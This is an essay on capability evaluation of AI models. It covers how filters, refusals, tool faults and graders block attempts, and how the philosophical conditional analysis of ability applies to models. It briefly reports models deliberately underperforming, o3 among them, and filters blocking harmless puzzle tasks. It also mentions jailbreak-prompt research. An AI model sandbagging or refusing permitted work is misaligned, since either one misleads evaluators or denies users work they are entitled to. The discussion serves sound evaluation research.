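# Capability elicitation in AI evaluations and the problem of blocked attempts

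## What a capability test measures and where an attempt can be stopped

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence model can do. An evaluator gives the model a series of tasks, such as answering graduate-level science questions or fixing software bugs, scores the results, and infers from the scores what the model can do more generally. Most models tested today are large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to produce text of their own. Many also work as agents, which issue commands, read the output, and continue through a long series of steps without a person directing each one.

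*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers and regulators use the results of capability tests to judge whether a system is safe to deploy, and that companies use them to judge whether it can take over a piece of work. Several provisions of the European Union's AI Act rely on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, its January 2026 call for comments on draft guidance, the US federal standards agency NIST says it wants sound evaluations to inform decisions about buying and installing AI.

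Negative results are especially important. If a test shows that a model cannot help a novice make a nerve agent, its developer has a reason to release it with lighter precautions, and a regulator has a reason to allow that. A few clean successes are nearly enough to show that a model can do something, but the conclusion that it cannot has to be inferred from failures. A model may fail because it lacks the knowledge or because something kept it from demonstrating an ability it has.

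Performance is what a model does on a given occasion, and capability is what it can do. An interpreter with laryngitis performs badly but still knows French. Evaluators try to close the gap through elicitation, which means getting a model to show a capability it has, whether by rewording the prompt, adding tools, sampling many answers or training the model further. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) says that evaluations without elicitation "risk significantly misestimating what a model can do". The document is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links the efforts of nine countries and the European Union. An estimate can be too low if default settings hide an ability, or too high if the evaluator tunes the prompt on the same questions that produce the final score.

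### One task, from the prompt to the grade

Cybench is a benchmark of 40 exercises from hacking competitions. In each, the agent must break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden string of characters, called the flag. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) ran a model through every exercise ten times, inside an isolated virtual computer with a command line and a Python interpreter. The score was lower than they expected, so they went back to the transcripts. An attempt at an exercise goes through several stages before it is graded, and it can fail at any of them.

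The first possible obstacle is the task itself, which may be faulty. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) manually reviewed the 50 tasks of a benchmark in which an agent serves the customers of a simulated airline. In 25 of them, they found an error or ambiguity that could cause a sensible response to be marked as a fail. These fails look the same as any other wrong answer in the score table.

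The evaluator then puts the task in a prompt, which can affect the result. Kirgis's team describe one evaluation in which the agent had instructions from the benchmark to abstain when unsure, and from the surrounding software to return as much as it could. In such a case, the evaluator sees a poor answer even though the model followed one of two incompatible instructions.

An attempt can next be stopped by the input filter, a separate program that scans requests for forbidden subjects. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a block on several Claude models arrives as a successful reply, with the same status code as a good answer, no text, and a short field giving "refusal" as the reason for stopping. A grading script that searches the empty text for the flag finds nothing and records a fail. Customers can also arrange for a fallback, in which another, often weaker, model answers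 instead. The reply names the model that produced it, but an evaluator who logs only the model requested will attribute the answer to the wrong model. Filters stop harmless work too. *EnigmaForge* (Eisner, 2026), a benchmark of logic puzzles hidden in old documents, recorded 206 blocks in 600 attempts with Claude Fable 5 and 585 in 600 with the later Fable 5.1, which scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on the 14 puzzles that got through.

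A prompt that passes the filter reaches the model itself, which consists of an architecture and its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If training never gave the model the skill, the run fails here, and the failure is plain from the transcript, which shows the agent trying one thing after another without success.

The model may also decline to try, since developers train models to refuse certain requests. A refusal differs from a failed attempt, because an attempt is an output best explained as aimed at the task, whether or not it succeeds. In the Cybench transcripts, Dubois and colleagues found runs in which the agent called a key step "too dangerous" or simply stopped halfway. Searching for words like "sorry" caught only some of these, because models phrase refusals in many ways. They sorted the runs into four grades: an earnest effort, some refusal followed by real progress, avoidance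 of the task without saying so, and persistent refusal in which the agent "never attempts the task". The evaluator may not be able to tell a trained refusal from a filter's block at a glance. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, note that both return the same stop reason. Another field can name the filter's category, but it is sometimes empty. A model may also hold back deliberately, as OpenAI's o3 did in a test when it reasoned that doing too well in physics would bring a penalty.

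Even if the model attempts the task, an output filter can cut its answer off partway. Anthropic advises customers to treat any text already received as incomplete and discard it, so half of a correct solution earns no credit.

An agent's output is often a command that other software has to carry out. If a program is missing, the log shows a line such as "command not found". Such failures are common. Kirgis and colleagues found that in many agent evaluations, errors in using tools account for more than half of the failed tasks. In one cybersecurity test, researchers raised performance by 10% just by installing missing Python packages. Some tool errors are the agent's fault. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) separates these from flaws in the test by comparing the tools promised in the prompt with the tools the agent has. A promised tool that is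 missing counts as a flaw in the test even if the agent succeeds without it, whereas misuse of a working tool counts as the agent's error.

The software and services around the tools can also fail. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports that crashes, interruptions at the model's provider and similar faults affected roughly 27% of trials on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and it excludes those trials from its analysis. It includes runs that hit the time limit, which are graded on whatever state the agent left behind, and 11.8% of those runs pass.

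The last component is the grader, which may be a person, another language model or a few lines of code. Kirgis and colleagues report two cases in which grading errors made a model look less capable than it was. A scoring bug in HCAST, a suite of tasks for agents, led evaluators to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. On CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published scientific results, too narrow a tolerance on numerical answers lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 17%. Transcripts from such cases show correct answers marked as failures. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that evaluators who see a 0% pass rate over many trials suspect the task or the grader before concluding that the model is incapable.

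A blocked attempt is a case in which an evaluator sets a task but something prevents the model from attempting it, or prevents its answer from counting. How early the block occurs strongly affects what evaluators can learn from the log. When a tool is missing or the grader is broken, the log still holds the model's work, and a patient reader can often tell how good it was. An upstream block, such as an input filter or a trained refusal, acts before there is any attempt, so the log contains no work to assess.

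### The weights and the system around them

Of these stages, only the model's reasoning and its trained refusals belong to the weights. The rest belong to the system, the complete product that a company builds around a model. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) describes the model as the core engine and lists filters, tools and sources of reference material among the parts that a system adds. A test of the system should keep the filters on, because users will encounter them. In a test of the model, the filters are background conditions that can affect the result, so the International Network asks evaluators to record whether safeguards were on or off and to justify the choice. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reports a consensus that systems need evaluating but no agreed method for doing it.

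Suppose an evaluator sets 100 tasks. A filter blocks 40 of them, and the model attempts the other 60 and solves 48. The score is 48% of all the tasks set, or 80% of the tasks that reached the model. The 48% estimates how often someone who uses this system will get a solved task, and the 80% estimates how often the model solves a task that reaches it. Neither figure measures how the model would have done on the 40 blocked tasks, which may well be harder than the rest because the filter did not pick them at random.

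Published evaluations differ in how they handle refused runs. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents, counts refused runs on Cybench as failures. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), on biosecurity tasks, calculates the pass rate only from runs that returned a valid decision. *PentestEval* (2025), a benchmark for the steps of a break-in, reruns refused tasks, but this made little difference because there were only 6 refusals in 648 runs. The choice matters much more when most of the runs are missing, as with Fable 5.1 on Eisner's puzzles. Its score over all 600 puzzles is 0.023, which Eisner treats as a lower bound and declines to rank as a zero.

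### Two opposite errors and four test cases

The obvious mistake is to judge a capable model incapable because its attempts were blocked. Someone may later switch off the filter, find a wording that gets past it, or train the refusals away, and the ability that the test missed will then be available. A natural remedy is to ignore the block and ask how well the model would do if it tried.

That remedy invites the reverse mistake. Even if no request in any wording would lead a model to attempt a task, it may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. An account of ability based only on whether the model would succeed if it tried therefore attributes to the model an ability it has no way of using. A regulator who relies on this account may restrict a model that poses no danger in practice, and a customer may pay for skills that never appear. An adequate account of capability has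 to avoid both errors, and correcting one can easily lead to the other.

We can check this with four imaginary models that all score zero on the same task, such as a Cybench exercise, each for a different reason.

The model behind a perfect filter has weights that would reliably solve the exercise if the prompt reached them. The filter blocks every version of the request, so the log contains only empty answers. Real filters let some requests through, as Fable 5.1's 14 puzzles show, but imagining a perfect one rules out the objection that rephrasing the request would be enough.

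The model trained never to attempt the task has no filter in front of it, so every prompt reaches it. It used to solve the exercise, but its developer trained it to refuse, without trying to erase the skill, and it now declines or changes the subject however the prompt is worded. Because the obstacle is in the weights, an evaluator who wants to set it aside, as one might with a filter, has to explain why that part of the model should not count.

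When a missing tool or a grading fault causes a model's attempts to fail, the log still shows skilled work. In the first case, the virtual computer lacks a program that the exercise requires, so the agent can't get the flag. In the second, the agent finds the flag and so completes the task, but the grader rejects its answer because of a stray space.

In the fourth case, the model never learned the task. It receives the prompt, makes a full attempt with every tool available, and is graded by a sound grader, but it fails every time because its training didn't give it the skill. The verdict "cannot" is meant for this case, and an account that doesn't reach that verdict here is of no use to an evaluator, however well it handles the other three.

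## The conditional account of human ability and its two counterexamples

Philosophers have long asked what someone would do if they tried, and many have used this idea to define ability. On the conditional account, a person can do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. The conditional "she would do it if she tried" must therefore be true of everyone who has the ability and false of everyone who lacks it.

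David Hume gave an early version in 1748, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) quotes. He defined liberty as a power of acting or not acting as the will determines: "if we choose to remain at rest, we may", and the same goes for moving. Hume and G. E. Moore were both concerned with free will. If earlier events cause everything that happens, it can seem that nobody could ever have acted differently. The conditional account avoids this conclusion because it may be true that a woman who stayed at home would have gone out if she had chosen to, even if earlier events caused her choice. In *Ethics* (1912), Moore treats it as an unquestionable fact that we would often have acted differently if we had chosen differently. He thinks we must admit this even if we could never have *chosen* differently, the possibility that gives rise to most of the later problems with the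 account.

Other philosophers extended the idea from free will to all abilities. Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, traces their disagreement over which verb the conditional should use. "Choose" fits badly because people do many things without choosing to, and a skilled performer may do worse by stopping to choose. After proposals such as "want", "wish" and "intend", many settled on "try". Jaster (2020), in *Agents’ Abilities*, uses "intend" but argues that the account fails with any verb.

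The conditional account is appealing because simpler accounts of ability fail. Someone sitting at a desk may be able to do a handstand, so having the ability can't require doing one now. It also takes more than the bare possibility of doing one. *Agentive Modals* (Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan, 2016) describes a small child, Susie, who hardly ever hits the dartboard. Her next dart might land in the bull's eye, yet we would hesitate to say that she can hit the bull's eye on this throw. Considering only what normally happens doesn't work either. It would be very odd for Susie to say "The world is everything that is the case", but she speaks English and clearly can. The conditional account separates the two cases, since she would say the sentence if she tried, but nobody would confidently claim that she would hit the bull's eye if she tried.

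Judgements about chance also favour the account. In *Ability vs. control*, Mandelkern (2024) imagines a basketball coach deciding which of five players should take a free throw. One of them, Ginger, makes 10% of her shots. If the coach asks for the chance that Ginger can make this one, the natural answer is 10%, which is the chance that she scores if she tries. The chance that she will in fact score is lower, because the coach may pick someone else.

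The account gets most everyday cases about right without using the notion of ability in its definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that anyone who rejects the account has to explain why it comes so close to being right.

### What makes a "would" sentence true

The standard theory of such sentences comes from Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, who developed slightly different versions around 1970. It ranks possible situations, which are complete ways things might have been, by how closely they resemble the actual one. "If Tom had dropped the glass, it would have broken" is true if the glass breaks in the closest situations in which Tom drops it. In those situations the floor is still stone, because Tom could drop the glass without the floor being different. Situations in which somebody has covered the floor with cushions are further away, so what happens in them doesn't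 affect whether the sentence is true.

In effect, we change only what we must to make the "if" part true. When it is already true, we change nothing. The actual situation resembles itself more than any other does, so what actually happens decides whether the sentence is true. If Tom did drop the glass and it bounced, the sentence is false. Some philosophers would count a few other situations as equally close, but Jaster shows that this makes no difference here, since the actual situation is still among the closest and one failure among those makes the sentence false.

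Applied to ability, the test is to find the closest situations in which the agent tries, and see whether she succeeds.

### Masks and the "nothing interferes" repair

Suppose a strong swimmer has a cramp in her leg. She can still try to swim, but in the closest situations in which she tries, she has the cramp and fails. The conditional is therefore false, and the account implies that she cannot swim. But she can, since she learned years ago and will swim again when the cramp passes.

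Philosophers call the cramp a mask because it stops someone from exercising an ability without removing the ability. Hoarseness, shyness or forgetting the words can also mask an ability to sing a song. An agent can also simply fail, as when a good golfer misses an easy putt. Since she tried and missed, it is false that she would have made the putt if she had tried, but most of us would still say she was able to make it. An agent can therefore have an ability even when the conditional is false.

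A defender of the conditional account can reply by distinguishing general from specific ability. A trained tennis player who is miles from a court has the general ability to serve, which doesn't depend on her current circumstances. She has the specific ability only when she is in a position to serve, with a racquet and ball in hand. If the account concerns only specific abilities, it is right about the swimmer, who can't swim here and now.

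This reply is reasonable for the cramp but less convincing for the golfer. Jaster imagines someone who usually hits the bull's eye, aims at it in perfectly favourable conditions, and misses. If we think she had the specific ability to hit it on that throw and merely failed to use it, then specific abilities can be masked too. Only someone who thinks that practically every detail of the situation, however small or random, helps determine whether she had the specific ability can avoid this conclusion. The reply also gives no account of general ability, which is usually what we mean when we say that somebody can swim.

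Bruce Aune proposed a different repair in 1963 by adding a condition to the "if" part. On his version, the swimmer can swim if it is true that she would swim if she tried *and nothing interfered*. Lewis similarly suggested defining poisons as substances that would kill if swallowed without their antidote. Jaster sees the appeal, since anyone who says that a swimmer would swim if she tried surely means in decent conditions, and bringing up a cramp can seem unfair.

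It is hard to say what counts as interference. Cramp, panic, bound legs and a crowded pool all do, and no list of examples would be complete. The only thing they have in common is that they stop the swimmer from swimming. "Nothing interferes" then means only that nothing stops her, which makes the repaired account trivial, because everybody would swim if they tried and nothing stopped them, including people who never learned how. A defender will want to reply that never having learned is a lack of ability, not an interference. But that reply explains interference in terms of ability, which is what the account was meant to explain.

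Jaster's other objection would apply even if we had a complete list. Suppose there are ten kinds of condition, and two dart players each hit the bull's eye in seven of them. One misses in conditions 1 to 3, the other in 4 to 6. "Nothing interferes" must then mean that conditions 1 to 3 are absent for the first player and that 4 to 6 are absent for the second. This gives two different conditionals, and so two different abilities, although both players plainly have the same ability to hit the bull's eye.

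If we excluded all six conditions for both players, the conditional would no longer distinguish better players from worse ones. Both players would satisfy the same conditional, because each hits the target in conditions 7 to 10. So would a third player who hits the target only in those four conditions and therefore misses more often than not. Jaster's own account is instead based on the proportion of relevant situations in which an agent succeeds.

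Kittle gives a starker case against the related idea that general abilities concern what people can do in normal conditions. Mary can memorise a shuffled pack of cards, but only while listening to heavy metal, and Marty can do it only while listening to classical music. Neither can do it in silence or with both kinds of music playing, so there are no conditions in which both succeed. It is also hard to say what conditions are normal for memorising a pack of cards. Kittle thinks the conditions that matter are the ones the speaker has in mind. These can be unusual, as when an army officer asks whether a bridge can hold soldiers marching in step.

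### Impeded intentions

In masking cases, the agent has the ability but the conditional is false. Keith Lehrer, Roderick Chisholm and Peter van Inwagen described the opposite cases, in which the conditional is true but the agent lacks the ability.

Van Inwagen's example is a patient in a coma, who cannot raise her arm. To apply the conditional account, we look for the closest situations in which she tries to raise it. People in comas don't try to do anything, so she must be conscious in these situations. There is nothing wrong with her arm, so when she tries to raise it, it goes up. So she would raise her arm if she tried, and the account implies that she can.

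The same thing happens with someone a cult has brainwashed so thoroughly that she cannot form any wish to leave. Suppose nobody guards the door. In the closest situations in which she tries to leave, the brainwashing has not taken hold, and she walks out. The conditional is therefore true, even though she cannot actually leave.

Jaster calls this the problem of the impeded intention. The agent would succeed if she intended to act, but she cannot form the intention. Replacing "intended" with "wanted", "chose" or "tried" doesn't help, because an agent in a coma can't do any of these.

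Both counterexamples arise from the rule for evaluating "would", which is to imagine that the person tries and keep every fact compatible with her trying. A cramp is compatible with trying to swim, so we keep it, and the account wrongly denies that the swimmer can swim. A coma is incompatible with trying, so we drop it, and the account wrongly implies that the patient can raise her arm. The account therefore counts obstacles that make an attempt fail but ignores those that prevent the attempt, which seems to be the wrong distinction for an ability to depend on.

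Jaster accepts the objection that in one sense the patient still has her abilities. This is clearest with a skill that takes years to learn. If the patient is a world-famous juggler, we can sensibly say that she can still juggle. But in an equally good sense she cannot juggle while she is in a coma, and the conditional account does not capture that sense.

Lehrer's own case, from 1968, involves a milder condition than a coma. A man, whom later writers call Larry, is offered a bowl of red sweets. He can't bring himself to touch one because he has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. Yet if he had chosen to take one, he would have. Some philosophers doubt this last step, and Mandelkern and colleagues are not fully convinced either, since a man with a phobia might well fail even if he tried.

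They give another example that doesn't depend on a phobia. Ann invites John to dinner, and he replies that he isn't able to come because he is going to a film. We can hear this as true, although he would get to the dinner without difficulty if he tried. But "not able" is looser here than in the coma case. Ann can fairly answer that John is able to come, since he only has to skip the film. Nobody could say anything similar about the coma patient, so the coma case remains the more serious problem for the account.

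A defender might also concede that the account ignores psychological obstacles, and offer it as an account of non-psychological ability only, which Larry has because his hands work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that our ordinary notion of ability seems to have both psychological and non-psychological requirements, and that this is the notion we wanted to understand. In 1973, Donald Davidson proposed taking the verb of action out of the "if" part, so that someone can do a thing intentionally if she would do it given desires and beliefs that made it reasonable. The encyclopedia answers that Larry's aversion keeps him from having the desire.

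### Adding "and she is able to try"

The obvious response is to amend the account to say that an agent can do something if she is able to try and would do it if she tried. The coma patient, the cult member and Larry all fail the added condition. Jaster thinks this is the right requirement, but it mentions an ability, which is what the account is supposed to explain.

We can apply the account again, this time to the ability to try. The patient is able to try to raise her arm if (a) she would try to raise it if she tried to try, and (b) she is able to try to try. But (b) is another ability that needs explaining, and explaining it the same way produces yet another, which leads to an infinite regress. If we stop at some point and just say that she is able, the account is circular, because it uses ability to define ability.

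Kittle argues that the seriousness of the problem depends on whether the conditional uses "choose" or "try". Because choosing is one particular kind of act, someone who prefers "choose" can offer the conditional as an account of every ability except the ability to choose, and explain that one separately. This makes the theory less general but doesn't refute it. The same reply isn't available for "try", because on the usual view trying is not a special kind of act that comes before the others. Trying to open a door is just doing whatever you think will open it. If trying is acting, then asking whether someone can try is asking whether they can act, which is what the conditional was meant to explain.

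This argument depends on the premise that trying is nothing more than acting. A defender of the conditional account could instead treat trying as a distinct mental event, such as an act of will, and explain separately what being able to try requires. But philosophers switched to "try" partly to avoid building a disputed theory of action into the meaning of "can", and the defender would lose that advantage.

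Chisholm tried in 1967 to spell out the extra condition without mentioning ability. He proposed that an outcome is in an agent's power if something she might undertake would bring it about and no existing cause is sufficient to stop her from undertaking it. In Kittle's counterexample, a woman called Kasumi is deciding at one o'clock whether to go for a bike ride or read a novel. She doesn't know that something she bought last month entered her in a prize draw. There is a 0.01% chance that someone will phone at 1:05 to tell her she has won a car, and she would then only need to confirm her details. Nobody phones.

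At one o'clock, it was not in Kasumi's power to claim the car at 1:06, because that depended on a phone call she knew nothing about. Yet she meets both of Chisholm's conditions. If she had tried to confirm her details, she would have secured the car, and nothing was yet sufficient to stop her from trying, because the call might still have come. An agent may therefore be unable to attempt something even though the attempt might happen.

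### The available-action repair

Mandelkern and colleagues offer the most developed recent repair. On their account, an agent can do something if and only if there is some action available to her such that, if she tried to do that action, she would do the thing in question. This drops the assumption that she has to try to do the thing itself.

The change helps with several awkward cases. Suppose the wires in a lift are crossed, so that the button for the second floor leads to the third and vice versa. A passenger who tries to go to the second floor will end up on the third, so on the simple account she can't get to the second. But she can, by pressing the button for the third floor. In another case, David, a healthy man, can breathe normally for the next five minutes, but he would breathe oddly if he tried to breathe normally. He will breathe normally if he gets on with writing a paper. In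 a third case, a freak gust blows a golfer's shot off course. He was still able to make the shot, because he would have made it if he had aimed to the right of a certain tree.

The account now depends on which actions are available. As a rule of thumb, Mandelkern and colleagues suggest that an action is available if the agent could reasonably decide on it, given the aim of doing the thing in question or of not doing it. She must also know that the action is a way of achieving that aim. They show why this knowledge matters with a grid of a hundred buttons, one of which wins a prize. Lizzie has one press and doesn't know which button wins. If each press counted as an available way to win, the account would imply that Lizzie can win, since one of the presses would do it. We wouldn't usually say that she can. Suppose instead that one of the buttons turned on the autopilot of a falling plane.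 If Lizzie told the crew that she could turn it on, they would be right to be angry when they learned that she didn't know which button to press.

However, a bystander who knows that the winning button is number seven might say that Lizzie can win, since she just has to press it. Mandelkern and colleagues conclude that "can" has two readings. On the subjective reading, which actions are available to an agent depends on what she knows about her circumstances. On the objective reading, it depends on all the relevant facts, including those she doesn't know.

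The notion of availability matters most when intentions are impeded. According to Mandelkern and colleagues, Larry could not reasonably decide to take a red sweet, given his phobia, so taking one is not available to him. It may still be true that he would take one if he tried, but the account no longer implies that he can.

Kittle answers by changing the story slightly. People can have phobias without knowing it, so suppose that Larry doesn't know about his. He looks at the bowl, thinks the sweets look nice, and decides in favour of having one. His phobia doesn't affect this reasoning, but it is strong enough to keep him from trying. By the rule of thumb, taking a sweet is now available to him. He would also still take one if he tried. The account therefore wrongly implies that he can take one.

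Kearl and Wallace, in *Agentive Modals and Agentive Modality*, independently make the same objection. In their version, a well-meaning therapist has misled a woman called Mari about her phobia. They note that a defender could insist on the objective reading. Mari's phobia is then a relevant fact whether or not she knows about it, so taking a sweet is not available to her. This gives the right answer, but it does so because the facts that settle what is available to Mari already include whether she is able to try, and the account doesn't explain what that ability is.

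Kittle presents the difficulty as a dilemma for any extra condition of this kind. If the condition does not correctly capture what it is to be able to try, cases like Larry's will still arise. If it does, then because trying is acting, the condition already captures what it is to be able to act, and the conditional is redundant.

Mandelkern and colleagues had anticipated a charge of circularity. They say they aim for "elucidation, not reductive analysis", meaning that they want to show how claims about ability connect with other claims, not to define ability in terms of something else. Kittle thinks this doesn't remove the dilemma, but it does make it less serious, because even without defining ability, the account explains why we hear two readings in the case of the hundred buttons. Linguists and philosophers of language continue to build on the account. Boylan's *Abilities and Success*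 (2019), for example, uses a version of it to explain why a lucky success need not show that the outcome was within someone's control. The account doesn't help when an agent never tries and we want to know whether she could.

Agents who act without trying are also a problem. Mandelkern later noticed that, on the available-action account, a comatose patient who is breathing is not able to breathe, since there is nothing she could try to do. He calls this "a useless bug in the system". Kittle adds that we say an asteroid can cause a mass extinction, although asteroids don't try to do anything. Mandelkern answers that some sentences of this kind express mere possibility, not ability. That is plausible for an asteroid, but it doesn't work for the golfers and swimmers the account was meant to cover.

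Lewis left notes for an account that replaces trying with the absence of obstacles. On this account, an agent can do something if some basic action would amount to doing it and there is no obstacle to that action. A basic action is one she performs without first doing anything else, such as raising an arm. An obstacle is whatever would prevent the action even if things were slightly different. Larry's phobia is an obstacle in this sense, whether or not he knows about it, so he cannot take the sweet.

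Kearl and Wallace agree that this deals with the phobia, but they think Lewis, too, takes the ability to perform basic actions for granted. They doubt that anyone will succeed in defining ability by a conditional, because so many attempts have failed. Past failures are weak evidence that future attempts will fail. Their stronger argument is that ability explains the conditional. A healthy person would raise her arm if she tried, and on their view this is true *because* she is able to raise it, so her ability cannot consist in the conditional being true.

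## The conditional account applied to language models

Philosophers have not found a conditional that defines human ability without exceptions, but an imperfect definition may still help people test AI models. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adopt the conditional account as such a definition. They acknowledge the standard counterexamples and take no view on whether a language model is an agent. Roughly, they propose that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task when it "tried". They work mainly on giving "tried" a meaning that an evaluator can check.

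Harding and Sharadin first separate the model from everything around it. They identify the model with a mathematical function, determined by its architecture and weights. The function takes a list of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in the model's vocabulary as a candidate for coming next. The background conditions include all the other software, which splits the prompt into tokens, uses the scores to pick the next token, adds hidden instructions, runs tools and filters the text.

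They also separate the question from its wording. In a test of two-digit addition, each question is a pair of numbers, and an answer is correct if it equals their sum. The evaluator can ask the model about the same pair with "What is 23 + 34?" or "What is the sum of 23 and 34?"

### Three requirements

Harding and Sharadin set three requirements for an account of capability and illustrate them with the example of Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries.

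Having an ability requires some reliability. If Kevin judges a single vase correctly, he may have guessed. Similarly, an imaginary program called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random, has some chance of producing any answer that a real model could give, yet it has hardly any abilities. How much reliability we should require depends on the task. For example, if the task is producing hate speech, a single success may be enough to worry about.

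The account must also separate competence from performance, because Kevin keeps his ability to judge porcelain even when it is too dark to use it. A language model's performance depends heavily on the conditions under which it is tested. Researchers have improved results by putting worked examples in the prompt, asking for step-by-step reasoning, and even changing how the text is split into tokens. Harding and Sharadin treat the ability as the same in each case and only the method of eliciting it as different.

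A simple definition meets both requirements. Under this definition, a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds under some background conditions. Harding and Sharadin believe that most machine learning researchers use this definition, but they reject it because it counts coincidental success as capability, which violates their remaining requirement. Kevin might have memorised the labels for all these vases, or he might be sorting them by apparent wear in a collection where the worn ones happen to be the forgeries. Either way, he would get every vase right without being able to detect a forgery.

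Real models have succeeded in similar ways. In 2019 Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen studied BERT, an early language model that scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Much of its success came from shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. It did worse on examples built so that the shortcuts gave the wrong answer. Another group tested whether GPT-4 could reason about causes and found that it had largely memorised one of the standard datasets.

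### What it is for a model to try

Harding and Sharadin add a conditional to the simple definition to exclude coincidences. On their account, a model can do a task if and only if there is some set of background conditions in which this conditional holds reliably across the questions: if the model's output is best explained by its being directed at the task, the output succeeds.

The phrase "some set of background conditions" means that failures under a bad prompt don't count against the model, as long as some other prompt brings out the ability. The "if" part replaces trying. It requires only that aiming at the task explains the output better than any rival explanation, and doesn't require will, wish or intention. We can judge such an explanation by its predictions. If a model wrote "57" because it was adding 23 and 34, it should write something else when the numbers change.

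This leads to a two-part behavioural test. An output counts as an attempt if (a) it changes when the evaluator changes the task, and (b) it stays the same when the evaluator changes only the wording. An incorrect output can still count as an attempt.

Suppose a model answers "57" to "What is 23 + 34?" We change 23 to 24, and the answer becomes 58. We go back to the original numbers, ask for "the sum of" them, and the answer is 57 again. The output passes both parts, so it was an attempt at addition, and a successful one.

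Now suppose the prompt is "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" The model again answers "57", which is the correct sum. But when we change 23 to 24, it still answers "57". The output fails part (a), and a better explanation is that the model was repeating the number in the instruction. We can test this too, by changing that number and checking whether the output changes to match.

Harding and Sharadin also give a prompt that tells the model to answer everything with a random number from 50 to 60 and then asks for the same sum. If the model answers "57", it is correct by luck, and we can detect this with part (b). If we write "plus" instead of the symbol, the answer will probably change even though the sum is the same. One rewording may not be enough, since the model will draw 57 again about one time in ten.

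The test works only if the evaluator chooses the right changes. Suppose a prompt template puts the correct answer before every question, as in "The answer is 57. What is 23 + 34?" If the evaluator changes 23 to 24 and the template updates the planted answer to 58, a model that only copies will pass both parts. Harding and Sharadin think the condition on trying rules out rigged prompts of this kind, but it does so only if the evaluator changes the question and leaves the planted answer alone. Otherwise, copying and adding give the same output.

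They admit other limits. In translation, almost any change of wording also changes the task, which leaves nothing to use for part (b). No behavioural test can distinguish two abilities that always produce the same behaviour. It can also be unclear how much an evaluator must reword a question before a memorised answer stops working. They therefore offer the test as one way of applying the definition and expect evaluators will sometimes have to look inside the model.

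Longer outputs make the test harder to apply. An agent working on a Cybench exercise rarely issues exactly the same commands twice, so "stays the same" has to mean something like "pursues the same approach", which somebody must judge. A stock refusal fails part (a), since it is the same whichever computer the agent is supposed to attack. But a refusal that mentions the target by name changes with the task, and a program comparing strings would mistake it for an attempt. Harding and Sharadin leave open what the test should be for systems with language models as components.

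Deliberate mistakes also make the behavioural test less reliable. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes a model instructed to answer wrongly whenever a correct answer might reveal dangerous information. It gave wrong answers to questions that it readily answered under other instructions. A deliberate error can change with the question and persist when the question is reworded, so it may pass the behavioural test for a failed attempt. The definition would not count it as one, because aiming at a wrong answer explains the output better than aiming at a right one. This difference is harmless in the experiment, since other instructions bring out the ability. But if training had taught a model to answer wrongly under every prompt, the behavioural test could wrongly suggest that the model was trying and failing.

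### The protocol

Harding and Sharadin turn the definition into a procedure for evaluators:

1. Decide what counts as doing the task, and generate many questions.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, such as different prompts or sampling settings, and carry out steps 3 and 4 for each.
3. Put every question to the model and record the output.
4. Test whether each output was an attempt, using a test chosen in advance, and throw away those that were not.
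5. Look at the success rate among the outputs that remain. If it is high enough in at least one set of conditions, the model has the ability. If there is no such set, it lacks the ability.

Suppose we ask a model 100 addition questions under two prompts. With a bare prompt, it attempts 90 and gets 60 of those right, a success rate of 67%. When told to work step by step, it attempts only 80 but gets 78 of those right, a success rate of 97.5%. Under the protocol, we use the second result and conclude that the model can add. The 20 questions it didn't attempt under that prompt have no effect on the rate.

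Step 4 is the main departure from ordinary scoring, which would count those 20 as wrong. It also makes the conditional part of the definition matter in practice, because only a failed attempt can show that "if it tries, it succeeds" is false. Evaluators already judge informally whether a model has attempted a task. Andy Zou and colleagues, who study prompts that get round a model's refusals, count a prompt as successful if the model makes "a reasonable attempt" at the harmful request. Harding and Sharadin point out that Zou's team never define the notion of attempting that this test relies on.

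Separating attempts from successes also helps explain why elicitation works. On Harding and Sharadin's view, worked examples in a prompt help partly by showing the model which task to attempt. Asking for step-by-step reasoning makes an attempt more likely to succeed, though no more likely to occur. The distinction also matters when comparing models. If one model works best with examples and another without, giving both the same prompt puts one at a disadvantage, so Harding and Sharadin would test each model under the conditions that suit it best.

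### A perfect filter

On this account, a filter is a background condition, so it does not change what the model itself can do. Harding and Sharadin imagine a filter that catches every harmful output before it reaches the user. The combined system of model and filter then lacks the harmful ability. The model keeps its general ability, because it would try and succeed under some background conditions without the filter. It lacks only the specific ability to do the task when deployed behind that filter.

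They compare this to a case from Mandelkern and colleagues, in which somebody has wrapped a vase in thick bubble wrap. We can't break the vase while it is wrapped, but we still have the general ability to break it. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) use a similar example in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*. A glass in a protective box is still fragile, and an evaluator should know whether she is measuring the glass or the glass in its box. They add that a hard enough shake can still break the glass inside the box.

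The same reasoning applies to a filter on inputs, and it seems right in both cases. If someone removes the filter, the ability is available immediately, without further training. But the definition specifies only what would make the claim true. An outside evaluator who can't switch the filter off can't run the protocol under the conditions the definition requires.

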